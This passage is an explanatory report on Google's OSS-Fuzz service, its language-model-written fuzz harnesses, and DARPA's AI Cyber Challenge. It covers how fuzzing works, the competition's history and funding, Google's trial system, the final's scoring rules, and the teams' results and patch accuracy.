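# Google's OSS-Fuzz team and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

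## Fuzzing, the AI Cyber Challenge and what Google gave it

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition that ran from 2023 to 2025. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid teams to build software that finds and repairs security flaws in other software without human help. The organizers called such software a cyber reasoning system (CRS). The systems worked on open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and reuse. In its launch announcement, DARPA (2023) cited a Linux Foundation figure that open-source code is part of roughly 80% of modern software stacks, in products from phones to electrical grids.

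Google was one of four AI companies that sponsored the competition. It gave the teams credits for its cloud and its language models, and its security staff advised them. Google also runs OSS-Fuzz, a free service that has tested open-source projects for flaws since 2016, and the organizers used OSS-Fuzz as the technical basis of the 2025 final.

### How fuzzing finds a flaw

Fuzzing means running a program on a very large number of generated inputs and watching for crashes or other faults. Suppose a program reads picture files that begin with the four letters PICT, followed by one byte for the length of the picture's title, then the title itself. The parser, the part of the program that takes the file apart, sets aside a fixed-size buffer of 16 bytes of memory for the title and copies in as many bytes as the length byte specifies. The programmer forgot to check that this number is 16 or less.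 A longer title therefore makes the parser overwrite memory used for something else, and an attacker who chooses the extra bytes can sometimes take control of the program.

Random inputs would almost never expose this. A random file has about a one in 4.3 billion (256⁴) chance of beginning with PICT, and the parser rejects any file that doesn't before it reads the title.

Coverage-guided fuzzing improves the odds by recording which parts of the code each input reaches. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it to produce more inputs. If the parser checks the four letters one at a time, a file that begins with P gets one step further than the others, so the fuzzer keeps it, and eventually one of its altered copies begins with PI. If the fuzzer changes one random byte of a 24-byte file on each try and always works from its most advanced file, it needs about 25,000 tries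 on average to arrive at PICT, which is a trivial amount of computing. The documentation of LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a widely used fuzzer, describes the same process.

A fuzz harness, also called a fuzz target, connects the fuzzer to the parser. It is a small program that passes the fuzzer's bytes to one part of the software under test. Code that no harness reaches stays untested, however long the fuzzer runs. Whoever writes the harness can also supply a seed corpus, the starting inputs that the fuzzer mutates. With one valid picture file in the corpus, the fuzzer would not have to search for PICT.

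An overflow does not always crash the program, though, because the parser may overwrite memory that the program never uses again. So people usually fuzz a version built with a sanitizer, a set of checks added by the compiler that stop the program and report errors such as writing outside a buffer. Anyone can then confirm the error by running the program again on the input that triggered the report. AIxCC called such an input a proof of vulnerability.

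### What OSS-Fuzz does for a project

OSS-Fuzz runs this procedure continuously on Google's computers, at no charge to the project. A maintainer or an outside volunteer first writes one or more harnesses. According to Google's guide for new projects, the project then needs three configuration files: one with information about the project, one that defines an isolated environment containing everything the build requires, and a build script. The script matters because, as Google's *FAQ* explains, the project must be compiled for fuzzing with a fresh compiler and special settings.

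From there the process is largely automatic, as Google describes in *Architecture*, a page of the service's documentation. OSS-Fuzz builds the project from its files and stores the finished harnesses. ClusterFuzz, the fuzzing system that Google also uses on Chrome, fetches the harnesses and runs them. When it finds a bug, it files a report and copies in the project's owners. Once the developers fix the bug, ClusterFuzz checks the fix and closes the report.

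OSS-Fuzz first files its reports in a tracker with restricted access, because a report with a working input is as useful to an attacker as to a maintainer. It makes each report public after the bug is fixed or after 90 days, whichever comes first. Google's *Bug Disclosure Guidelines* allow up to 14 more days if the developers have already scheduled a release with the fix.

According to Google (2024), by June 2024 the service had found over 11,000 vulnerabilities that projects then fixed, across more than 1,200 projects. Both this scale and the projects' shared layout made OSS-Fuzz useful to a competition. Every project has its build script, environment and harnesses arranged in the same way, so a system that can build and fuzz one can, in principle, build and fuzz the rest.

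### Oliver Chang and the AI-written harnesses

OSS-Fuzz still relied on people to write the harnesses and fix the bugs, and both jobs were laborious. Oliver Chang, whose name appears on early OSS-Fuzz announcements, was one of the Google engineers who set out to automate harness writing. In *A New Chapter for OSS-Fuzz*, Ruhstaller and Chang (2018) reported that the service had sent developers over 9,000 bug reports in just under two years. They offered projects between $1,000 and $20,000 to integrate with it, to offset the work of setting up fuzzing properly. They also mentioned that Google was already using software to generate sample harnesses, some years before language models could write usable code.

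The available sources support describing Chang as one of the founders and main engineers of OSS-Fuzz, but little more. His GitHub profile calls him a "co-founder of OSS-Fuzz" and a senior staff engineer working on open-source security at Google. A conference biography on Sched says that Abhishek Arya, who leads Google's open-source and supply-chain security work, built OSS-Fuzz. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the first systematic study of AIxCC, cites the service as the work of Arya, Chang, Jonathan Metzman, Kostya Serebryany and Dongge Liu.

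In August 2023, the month AIxCC also became public, Google (2023) announced that it had used its language models to increase fuzzing coverage in OSS-Fuzz projects without anyone writing the extra code by hand. At that stage the model drafted a harness and corrected it when it failed to compile. Google released the framework as open source in January 2024. By then it had tried the method on more than 300 projects and increased the number of lines that fuzzing reached in 160 of them, by up to 29%. The new harnesses had also found two vulnerabilities, in cJSON and libplist, projects that had been in OSS-Fuzz for years.

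*Leveling Up Fuzzing* (Chang, Liu and Metzman, 2024), a post on Google's security blog that November, reported a larger result. It divides a developer's work into five steps: draft a harness, get it to compile, run it briefly and correct its obvious mistakes, run it for longer and find the cause of any crashes, and fix the vulnerabilities. The model now carried out the first four. Its harnesses reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 projects and led to the discovery of 26 new vulnerabilities.

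One of the 26 was in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet relies on for encryption. The team reported it on September 16, 2024, and a fix came out a month later. They estimated that the flaw had probably been there for two decades and that no existing human-written harness could have found it. This is stronger evidence for the method than the line counts are, because the affected projects had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours.

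A fuzzer can also reach a faulty line of code and still miss the bug. In the picture example, a valid file with a ten-character title runs every line of the faulty copying code without triggering the error. Chang and colleagues saw a real case of this in cJSON, where an AI-written harness found a new vulnerability in a function that a human-written harness already tested.

People still reviewed the crashes before a report went out, and Chang and colleagues said they aimed to remove that review. This is difficult because a badly written harness can misuse a function and cause a crash that isn't the project's fault. The conference profile *Oliver Chang* lists him as a co-author of a 2026 paper on reducing such false positives in OSS-Fuzz-Gen, Google's harness-writing framework.

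### The competition from launch to final

DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, held from 2014 to 2016, also tested autonomous systems on software flaws, but it ran on a special-purpose operating system and did not involve language models. AIxCC used real open-source projects written in C and Java.

DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge on August 9, 2023, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to supply technology and expertise, and the Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, joined as an adviser. Teams could apply for funding as small businesses or enter an open track at their own expense. The prize fund at launch was $18.5 million, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF to Support DARPA on New AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2023), and the plan allowed for up to five finalists.

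A second government agency, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), joined in March 2024 because of the rise in attacks on hospitals. According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, the agency committed $20 million to prizes and to bringing the teams' technology into use. The prize fund rose to $29.5 million and the number of finalists to seven.

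Woeste's *Hack to the Future* counts 42 entries for the semifinal, held in August 2024 at DEF CON, another Las Vegas security conference. The organizers had planted flaws in versions of five well-known programs, including the Linux kernel and the database engine SQLite. DARPA (2024) reported that the systems together found 22 of these flaws and patched 15, and also found one real bug, in SQLite. To collect prize money and compete in the final, each of the seven best teams had to agree to release its system as open source afterwards.

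The finalists then had a year to improve their systems. In the final, the systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. DARPA announced the results at DEF CON in August 2025. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, came first. Trail of Bits, a security company, came second, and Theori, a team from the United States and South Korea, came third. The other four finalists were Fuzzing Brain (all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain), Shellphish, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse.

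DARPA paid out the prize fund in three stages. Its *AIxCC* page lists $7 million for small businesses in the first phase. Each of the seven finalists received $2 million at the semifinal, and the top three teams in the final won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. DARPA and ARPA-H then added $1.4 million for teams that integrate their technology into software relevant to critical infrastructure.

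### Google's support and the use teams made of it

Google's first contribution in kind was for the semifinal. Shortly before the event, Google promised each qualifying team $5,000 in cloud credits, up to $1 million in total, in *Supporting competitors for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. Teams could spend the credits on Gemini, Google's family of language models, and other services. If only the 42 entrants qualified, the offer was worth at most $210,000.

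According to the same announcement, Google's security experts would advise the competition on projects and infrastructure and help develop the baseline for evaluating participants. Google's OSS-Fuzz and Security Engineering teams had already helped the organizers design the challenges and had built their own trial system to test them. There is no published dollar value for this work.

The sums were larger for the final. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in language-model credits, or $50,000 for each finalist. Microsoft provided credits for Azure, its cloud service, in the semifinal. The final also ran on Azure, where each team had $85,000 to spend on computing.

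Zhang and colleagues obtained the organizers' records and published what each team spent in the scored final. The figures, added up by company, show that little of the model spending went to Google.

| Company | Model credits given for the final | Spent on its models in the scored final |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $350,000 | about $54,800 |
| OpenAI | $350,000 | about $19,700 |
| Google | $350,000 | about $4,600 |

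The seven finalists spent roughly $79,000 on language models, about 6% of it on Gemini. Team Atlanta spent $2,800 on Gemini, Fuzzing Brain $1,600, Theori about $200 and Lacrosse less than $100. The other three have no recorded Gemini spending.

Teams may have used some of the 99% of Google's gift that they did not spend in the scored round during the year of development before it, since DARPA describes the credits as support for developing the systems. No breakdown by company has been published for that year. No team used up its model budget in the final, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's totals are also small compared with what they gave. The comparison between companies is more informative because all three gave equal amounts and teams were free to choose among their models. Teams spent about twelve times as much on Anthropic's models as on Google's.

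The teams spent about $277,000 on Azure computing, roughly three and a half times what they spent on language models, and used much of that computing power to run fuzzers. All seven systems ran many fuzzers in parallel, on projects that the organizers had taken from OSS-Fuzz or added to it for the competition.

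## Google's trial system and the use of OSS-Fuzz in the final

In December 2023 DARPA published draft rules and a preview of its first sample challenge, a version of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) with a known flaw. Google's OSS-Fuzz and Security Engineering teams tested the competition by building a CRS for this challenge. Google described the system in a June 2024 blog post. It used little AI, so it gives a rough idea of how far existing open-source tools could get without AI.

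DARPA's draft *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)* (2023) required systems to submit an input that triggered a flaw through a supplied harness, evidence that they understood the flaw, and a patch.

### Fuzzing the kernel

The fuzzing itself was straightforward for ordinary programs in C or Java. The challenges used the same interface as OSS-Fuzz, so fuzzers such as libFuzzer worked on them directly.

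The kernel was harder to fuzz. Programs use system calls to request services from it, such as opening a file. Syzkaller, an established kernel fuzzer, generates sequences of system calls and runs them on the whole kernel. DARPA's challenge came with a harness for one part of the kernel, and a proof of vulnerability had to be an input for that harness. Syzkaller doesn't produce such inputs, so the team chose AFL, a general-purpose fuzzer that does, although people normally use it on ordinary programs.

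AFL also needs a record of which code each input reaches, and it could not collect this inside the kernel. The team compiled the kernel with KCOV, which records the kernel code that runs, and KASAN, a sanitizer for kernel memory, and ran it in a virtual machine. They wrote a wrapper around DARPA's harness. For each input from AFL, the wrapper ran the harness, read KCOV's data and copied it into the shared memory where AFL keeps its coverage counts. It also searched the kernel's log for a KASAN error. The team adapted this design from an older Cloudflare blog post so that the wrapper would work with any kernel harness in the competition.

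DARPA's sample harness opened files without closing them. Because Linux limits how many files a program can hold open, a fuzzing run would soon have become useless. The team fixed this by closing the leftover files after each input.

With this setup AFL could fuzz the kernel, but hours of fuzzing did not find the flaw unless the team supplied seeds that were already close to an input that would trigger it. Google's engineers blamed the complicated input format and slow execution.

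The picture parser from the previous section shows how these two problems make each other worse. Suppose the parser compares all four letters of PICT at once. A file that begins with P or PI then gets no further than any other file, so the fuzzer has to hit all four letters by chance, which takes about 4.3 billion tries. That is five days at 10,000 tries a second, or 16 months at 100. If the fuzzer instead starts from a 24-byte file that begins with PICS, it has only one letter to correct, which takes about a minute even at 100 tries a second.

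Anyone who supplies a seed like that has already done most of the work of finding the flaw. The trial covered only one flaw, and Google did not publish the number of runs or their exact length, so the trial illustrates the problem well but does not measure how often fuzzing fails.

### Finding the guilty commit and undoing part of it

Once a fuzzer has found an input that causes a crash, the rest of the trial system's method is mechanical. As evidence of understanding, the system could provide the name of the sanitizer that reported the error, which appears in the crash report, and the commit (a recorded change to the project's code) that introduced the flaw.

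The system uses bisection to find the commit that introduced the flaw. It runs the version halfway through the project's history on the crashing input. If that version crashes, the flaw was introduced in the first half, and otherwise in the second. The system repeats this on the half with the flaw until one commit remains. Searching 1,000 commits takes about ten tests.

Undoing the whole commit that caused a crash may also remove changes that the program needs. The team therefore used delta debugging, which undoes different parts of the commit until the crash is gone and the program still passes its functional tests.

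Suppose the picture program originally had a check that a title is no longer than 16 bytes, and that one commit then made four changes:

1. It added support for colour pictures.
2. It corrected the spelling of an error message.
3. It deleted the check on the title's length.
4. It added a command that prints the title.

The functional tests cover colour pictures and the print command. Delta debugging might then proceed like this:

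| Parts undone | Does the input still cause a crash? | Do the tests pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | No | No, colour and printing are gone |
| 1 and 2 | Yes | No, colour is gone |
| 3 and 4 | No | No, printing is gone |
| 3 | No | Yes |

The last attempt restores the check and keeps everything else, and is exactly the patch a programmer would write.

Now suppose there never was a check. The third part of the commit introduced titles, and the programmer forgot to limit their length. If the system undoes this part, the program can no longer read titles and the tests fail, but if the system keeps it, the overflow stays. The right fix is a new line that rejects any length above 16. Delta debugging can't add that line because it only chooses among lines already in the old or new version of the program.

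The result also depends on the tests. If none of them covered titles or the print command, the system would accept a patch that removed titles from the program. Google's engineers called the approach "rather brute force" and expected it to fail on more complicated patches, because it works without any understanding of the code.

### Google's suggestions and the finalists' systems

The team presented these weaknesses as places where AI could help. For the fuzzing problem, they suggested having a language model read the harness's source code and write seed inputs, or a script that generates them. They cited similar experiments by Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of New York University.

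A year later, six of the seven finalists had language models write Python scripts that generate inputs, according to Zhang and colleagues. The seventh, Lacrosse, had its models write the inputs directly. Scripts help with binary formats. In the picture format, the length byte has to match the title, and a script can calculate it, while a model writing raw bytes has to get every byte right itself.

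Theori (2025) built its system around this idea. For each harness, a model wrote an "input encoder", a Python function that takes meaningful values such as a user name and a password and packs them into the bytes the harness expects. The system tested the encoder separately by pausing the program and checking that a test value had arrived in the right variable. Every later attempt on the same harness could reuse the encoder, so the model only had to work on triggering the bug.

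Theori also went beyond what Google's engineers had suggested, which was mainly to use models to help the fuzzer. Its models could find a bug and write the input that triggers it without any fuzzing. When such an input failed, the system gave it to the fuzzers as a seed, and sometimes a fuzzer then crashed the program before the model did. Fuzzing Brain relied on models even more heavily. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a comparison based on interviews with the other teams, about 90% of Fuzzing Brain's proofs of vulnerability came from direct AI reasoning. Trail of Bits had not yet seen the other teams' code and called its descriptions a best guess.

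Google's second suggestion concerned static analysis, which looks for flaws in code without running it. Static analysis produces many false alarms, and it is often hard to prove that an input can reach the suspicious code. About 99.9% of the reports Theori got from Infer, its conventional analysis tool, were false alarms.

It therefore filtered reports in two steps. A model first scored every report, at about $0.001 each. An AI agent (a model that can use tools over many steps) then examined the top 20%, or fewer if the task's budget ran out, at about $0.50 each. For 10,000 reports, scoring would cost about $10 and the agent about $1,000, compared with $5,000 if the agent examined every report. However, a real bug with a low score would never reach the agent.

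Google's engineers proposed having a model write each patch. The system would then compile the patch, run the crashing input and the tests, and return any errors to the model. All seven finalists built a loop of this kind, although 42-b3yond-6ug left out the project's own tests. Google's team also recommended showing models only the functions named in the crash report, to stay within their input limits, but by the final every system had a model that could search the whole codebase for the code it needed.

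None of this shows that the finalists followed Google's advice. Dolan-Gavitt's experiments came before the post, and Theori had decided from the outset to put language models first.

### From the semifinal to OSS-Fuzz

*AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)* (Wheeler, 2024) lists the semifinal's five projects as Jenkins, the Linux kernel, Nginx, SQLite3 and Apache Tika. Zhang and colleagues report that preparing each one took the organizers a lot of engineering work.

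Competitors also had trouble with the builds. In *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas, a core member of 42-b3yond-6ug, recalls that the team's system did nothing on one or two projects. The team had not tested those builds beforehand, and build errors stopped the system before its fuzzers could be useful. But it was the only system to find a flaw in the kernel, the target that had given Google's engineers so much difficulty.

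The semifinal also awarded points for a patch only if the system had found the flaw itself. DARPA's draft rules gave more weight to patches than to discoveries. In an example with a maximum of 50 points, a system that found every flaw but patched none scored at most 16.6, less than one that found and patched only a quarter of them. But a system that was good at patching and poor at discovery had few chances to earn points for its patches. For the final, the organizers let systems earn points for patching flaws they had not found, and adopted the OSS-Fuzz format.

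To choose the projects, the organizers first listed open-source software that matters to critical infrastructure and healthcare. Some of it was not yet in OSS-Fuzz, and Google's OSS-Fuzz team helped add the highest-priority projects. The organizers dropped the Linux kernel, so the problem that Google's AFL wrapper solved no longer existed in the final. Google had remarked that ordinary C and Java challenges worked like OSS-Fuzz projects, and this now applied to every challenge.

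The AIxCC organizers made their own copy of OSS-Fuzz. They kept it compatible with the public version so that the challenges would resemble real repositories, and recommended that teams practise on public projects. The same short commands built a project's environment, compiled its harnesses with a chosen sanitizer, and ran a harness on a given input to reproduce a crash.

### What a competitor received

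Systems in the final received their challenges automatically. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), each challenge contained the source code, the tools for building and running it, and a deadline. Every scored challenge also included libFuzzer-style harnesses. The teams did not know the projects in advance.

In a 12-hour full scan, the system searched the whole codebase. In a six-hour delta scan, it also received a proposed change to the code and had to find flaws that the change introduced or exposed. The scored round had 16 full scans and 32 delta scans, drawn from 24 projects. During some challenges, the organizers also sent a report of a suspected flaw, and the system could earn points by judging whether the report was correct.

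A delta scan thus includes the suspect change, whereas Google's system had to find it by bisection. Undoing part of that change is still not a safe way to patch. DARPA gives the example of a change to a project's settings that enables old, faulty code. Disabling the code again would stop the crash but leave the fault in place.

The number of harnesses ranged from one for the video decoder dav1d to 55 for nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic. AIxCC's *Arch Assembly Full* lists 17 for a full scan of Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files. One of the flaws planted in POI lets a malformed email attachment keep the program reading endlessly. An input can trigger it through the harness for that attachment format, so a system that spent its time on the spreadsheet harnesses would have missed it.

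Teams had three unscored practice rounds, in April, May and June 2025, before the scored round began on June 26. The systems had to run without help from their builders in each practice round, as in the final.

### What the teams reused, and what broke

At the most basic level, the teams reused OSS-Fuzz's builds. A CRS has to compile the same project many times, separately for debugging information, coverage measurement, each sanitizer and each attempted patch. Theori called this a difficult problem in general, "only made possible by the packaging already done by oss-fuzz".

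Public inputs were also useful. Five teams brought seed corpora collected before the competition, and four of these drew on OSS-Fuzz or ClusterFuzz. The teams didn't know which projects would come up, so their systems had to match seeds to harnesses during the round. 42-b3yond-6ug collected inputs that had triggered past bugs in OSS-Fuzz projects and sorted them by file type. A PDF that crashed one program is a reasonable starting point for testing any other program that reads PDFs. If a project was new to the system, a language model selected file types based on the project's harnesses.

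The same team used old OSS-Fuzz bugs to test its system. According to lkmidas, it gathered more than 200 bugs from over 80 projects but could use only about 80 of the bugs, from around 40 projects. Some of the supposed C projects turned out to be written in C++, for example, and others failed to build with the competition's modified OSS-Fuzz images.

Teams also had to tell bugs apart, because a fuzzer can produce thousands of inputs that trigger the same bug. Zhang and colleagues report that Trail of Bits, Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug used ClusterFuzz's method for grouping duplicate crashes. Other teams compared the function calls that led to each crash, sometimes using a language model to judge unclear cases.

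But shared tooling also encouraged teams to assume that every project would behave in the standard way, and Zhang and colleagues found several that did not. A challenge based on the image library libavif used FuzzTest, a testing framework that starts its own fuzzer. The challenges based on PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, downloaded their own copy of the fuzzer Jazzer, bypassing the version the teams' systems had installed. Wireshark, a network analysis program, followed the standard format, but its 47 harnesses took up about 455 megabytes each, more than 20 gigabytes in total, and some systems ran out of disk space or memory.

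These failures had little to do with how well a system could find bugs. Zhang and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf fuzzer under laboratory conditions, and it found some of the same flaws.

Even the winner, Team Atlanta, came close to a failure of this kind. Its code to stop the system from patching the harnesses recognized them by the word "fuzz", which had appeared in the harness files of every earlier challenge. The team discovered the mistake in a test only hours before the deadline, after it had submitted its final version. According to lkmidas, 42-b3yond-6ug usually needed a day or two to repair its system whenever the organizers changed the rules, the OSS-Fuzz images or the way they built projects.

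### The challenges without harnesses

The OSS-Fuzz format also limited what the final tested. DARPA defined a vulnerability as a flaw that could cause a crash through one of the supplied harnesses. A system earned no points for proving a flaw, however serious, in code that no harness reached.

The organizers included five challenges without harnesses, based on the FreeRTOS kernel, jt808, lwIP, OpenSSL and sms4j. DARPA classed them as unscored research, so teams had little reason to spend time on them. Fuzzing Brain, for instance, wrote 23 strategies for its system, and only one was for challenges without harnesses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future competitions require systems to write their own harnesses and handle arbitrary build systems. The competition's official archive includes a tool called SHERPA that generates harnesses.

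To use the finalists' systems on a project outside OSS-Fuzz, someone first has to write a build script and at least one harness. The final did not measure how well the systems could do that work themselves. Google had been using language models to write harnesses since 2023, but the final awarded no points for this ability.

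## What the final showed about finding and patching bugs

The seven finalists' systems had 143 hours to find 63 synthetic vulnerabilities that the organizers had inserted into real code, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The organizers wrote most of them by hand, inspired by known past flaws, so that language models could not recall the answers from their training data.

### How the scoring worked

DARPA gave up to 2 points for a proof of vulnerability (PoV), up to 6 for a patch, and up to 1 for correctly judging a report of a suspected flaw. Each of these values shrank with time, according to a factor that fell from 1 at the start of a challenge to 0.5 at the deadline:

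time factor = 0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × total time)

A system could earn more by submitting a bundle, which states that a certain patch fixes the flaw behind a certain PoV. A correct bundle added half the combined value of the PoV and the patch, plus up to 3 points if it also included the matching report of a suspected flaw. A wrong bundle cost points instead. Finally, the organizers multiplied the total for each challenge by an accuracy multiplier, in which r is the share of the system's submissions that were accurate:

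accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

If a system submits a PoV one hour into a six-hour challenge and a patch at three hours, and correctly pairs them in a bundle, the PoV earns 2 × (0.5 + 5/12) = 1.83 points and the patch earns 6 × (0.5 + 3/12) = 4.5. The bundle adds half of their sum, 3.17, for a total of 9.5 points. If only half of the system's submissions on this challenge were accurate, a multiplier of 0.9375 would reduce the score to 8.9. At 25% accuracy, the score would be 6.5.

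A bad patch could lower a system's score by more than the multiplier alone would. If the patch in this example did not stop the crash, it would earn nothing, and the bundle would subtract half the value of the PoV. Only one of the three submissions would be accurate, and the system would end up with about 0.7 points.

To count as a fix, a patch had to stop every PoV for the flaw, including those from the other teams and the organizers. A patch that blocked only the input its own system had found would often fail this test.

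### The headline results

DARPA reported that the systems together found 54 of the 63 synthetic vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43. Its article gives the patch rate as 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified", but 43 is 68% of all 63 vulnerabilities and about 80% of the 54 found.

*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Andrew Carney's slides for the results ceremony, gives lower percentages of 77% found and 61% patched because the organizers had then counted 70 synthetic vulnerabilities. They later corrected that total to 63, but the counts of 54 found and 43 patched did not change.

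In the semifinal, the competing systems found 22 (37%) of the 59 flaws that the organizers had planted and patched 15 (25%). The average time to a patch fell from two hours in the semifinal to 45 minutes in the final. These are large improvements, but the projects, their format and the patching rules had also changed.

The 54 flaws are also the combined total from seven systems. According to Zhang and colleagues, Team Atlanta submitted 43 correct PoVs, the most of any team, and some of those were for real flaws that nobody had planted. Lacrosse submitted one. A maintainer who runs a single system should therefore expect it to find less than 86% of the flaws.

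DARPA's figure of about $152 per competition task needs similar care because Carney defined it as the cost of one success, which could be a PoV, a patch, a judgement on a report or a bundle. The teams spent $359,000 in total, enough for about 2,400 successes at $152 each. Only about 430 submissions were both correct and eligible for points, so the average presumably includes duplicates. Lacrosse's system alone generated over 1,200 PoVs for one flaw.

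Dividing each team's total spending by its number of correct patches gives a better estimate of the cost per fix: about $1,600 for Theori, $2,100 for Trail of Bits and $3,300 for Team Atlanta. These figures include all the searching and failed attempts.

### What AI added to fuzzing

All seven systems ran fuzzers, so the number of flaws they found does not measure how much the language models contributed. Zhang and colleagues, who include members of several teams and of the organizing company Kudu Dynamics, tried to separate the models' contribution from the fuzzers'. They ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer on the same challenges three times, for up to six hours each, with 16 processor cores per harness. They counted a flaw as findable by fuzzing if any run found it.

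The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws. This result overstates what fuzzing alone would have achieved in the competition, because the researchers ran it only on harnesses they knew led to a flaw. A competing system had to divide its computing power among as many as 55 harnesses.

The competitors found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. One was in Apache Commons Compress, a Java library for archive files. An attacker can use "../", which means "go up one folder", in an archive's file names to write files outside the intended folder. The library cleaned up such names before URL-decoding them instead of after, so a name containing "%2e%2e%2f", the encoded form of "../", could get through the clean-up and then turn into "../".

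A fuzzer has to find that sequence more or less by chance, but a language model can read the code, detect that the two steps are in the wrong order, and write the encoded name directly.

Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in delta scans, where the system was given a specific change to inspect. This made it much easier for a model to work back from the suspicious code to an input.

Language models can reasonably be credited with finding most of the 22 flaws, although the competition's logs are too incomplete to prove this for each flaw. Only a few teams had improved their fuzzers in ways that didn't involve AI, yet most teams found flaws that the fuzzer couldn't reach. The clearest example is Fuzzing Brain, which added only language models to ordinary parallel fuzzing and still found several of these flaws.

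The models mattered most in Java. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 C flaws but only 4 of the 23 Java flaws. Java projects often take highly structured inputs such as XML, which random changes tend to break. Many of the Java flaws made the program hang or run out of memory, and fuzzers handle such flaws badly. OSS-Fuzz's seed corpora were also worse for Java than for C.

Seven flaws were not found by the fuzzer or any competitor. Triggering two of them, in the data-transfer program curl, required an input that would still be correct after encryption or similar arithmetic, which the models kept getting wrong. Others were among the six planted flaws that a single PDFBox harness could reach, all of which made the program hang or run out of memory. Once a fuzzer triggered an easy one, the repeated hangs kept it from reaching the rest.

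### How difficult the planted flaws were

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, described the six flaws planted in his project in *AIxCC curl details* (2025) and was unimpressed by them. Three were null-pointer errors, in which the program uses an invalid memory address, and the organizers had put each in a made-up network protocol. Another flaw copied a web header of any length into a 64-byte buffer, much like the picture parser's mistake. Stenberg suspected that many current tools could find such flaws and said future competitions should be harder, but he had not looked much at the other projects.

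The results partly support him. A basic fuzzer could find about half of the final's flaws, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the challenges did not mainly reward solving exceptionally hard problems. In some cases this was deliberate. The organizers' documents say, for example, that the Wireshark and shadowsocks challenges were meant to test patching and the ability to tell similar bugs apart.

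However, curl is a poor example of flaws that were too easy. The ordinary fuzzer missed at least four of curl's six flaws, and no competitor could trigger two of those four. Stenberg was judging how easy the mistakes were to spot in the source code, while the competition required an input that triggered them.

Taesoo Kim, the Georgia Tech professor who led Team Atlanta, says in OpenSSF's podcast interview *From Skeptics to Believers* (2026) that it is fairly easy to point to suspicious places in code, and much harder to construct an input that reaches one of them and triggers the flaw. His team spent far more time constructing inputs.

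The requirement also addresses a problem that Stenberg raises. A commercial AI tool had recently reported over 600 potential issues in curl, and he thought that sorting the real flaws from the rest might be the teams' main obstacle. A working PoV shows that a reported flaw is real, but requiring one excludes real flaws that nobody manages to trigger.

### Why reliability decided the ranking

The table gives each team's points before the accuracy multiplier, the points it lost to the multiplier, and its final score, from Carney.

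| Team | PoVs | Patches | Bundles | Judging reports | Lost to inaccuracy | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.7 | 171.1 | 136.4 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.5 | 101.2 | 65.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 58.1 | 110.3 | 53.6 | 5.0 | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 54.8 | 77.6 | 28.3 | 6.5 | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.9 | 54.3 | 25.3 | 8.5 | 0.1 | 135.9 |
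| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.4 | 14.2 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 9.6 |

Team Atlanta won by a wide margin mainly because its system kept running. The organizers released the challenges in seven phases. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of activity from Trail of Bits' system after the third phase or from Theori's after the fourth, although both had been competitive until then. The later phases contained many flaws that an ordinary fuzzer could find, so a system could collect a lot of points just by continuing to run. The researchers estimate that a system that ran reliably with only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

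42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for PoVs, but a bug in the code that submitted its patches left it with almost no points for patching. Lacrosse's system ran out of resources and crashed. Even Team Atlanta's system did not work on any challenges based on Apache POI.

Team Atlanta had planned for such failures by building several largely independent systems, three of which looked for bugs. One made extensive changes to how a project was compiled, which is powerful but can easily break a build, while another made no such changes. If one failed, the others kept working. The team also used more of its budget than any other team, including 87% of its cloud allowance. Spending alone doesn't explain the result, since Fuzzing Brain spent almost as much on computing and scored less than half as many points.

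Because of these breakdowns, the final scores are a poor guide to which system was best at finding flaws. The Java scores are a somewhat better guide, because the organizers released all but one of the Java flaws in the first two phases, when most systems were still running. Theori earned the most points for Java PoVs, ahead of Team Atlanta.

Accuracy decided second place. Before the accuracy multiplier, Theori had 227 points and Trail of Bits had 220. But only 44% of Theori's submissions were correct, compared with 89% of Trail of Bits', and the resulting penalty moved Theori down to third, which paid $1.5 million less than second.

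Theori submitted patches even for flaws that it could not trigger. According to Team Atlanta, three of these patches were correct, which shows that a model can sometimes fix a flaw from the source code alone. Team Atlanta's system could also do this, but the team decided after long discussion not to use the feature.

### Whether the patches were right

The teams' patch accuracy varied enormously. The percentages below come from Zhang and colleagues, and the numbers of correct patches follow from them.

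| Team | Patches counted | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 | 79.2% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33.3% |
| Theori | 63 | 20 | 31.7% |
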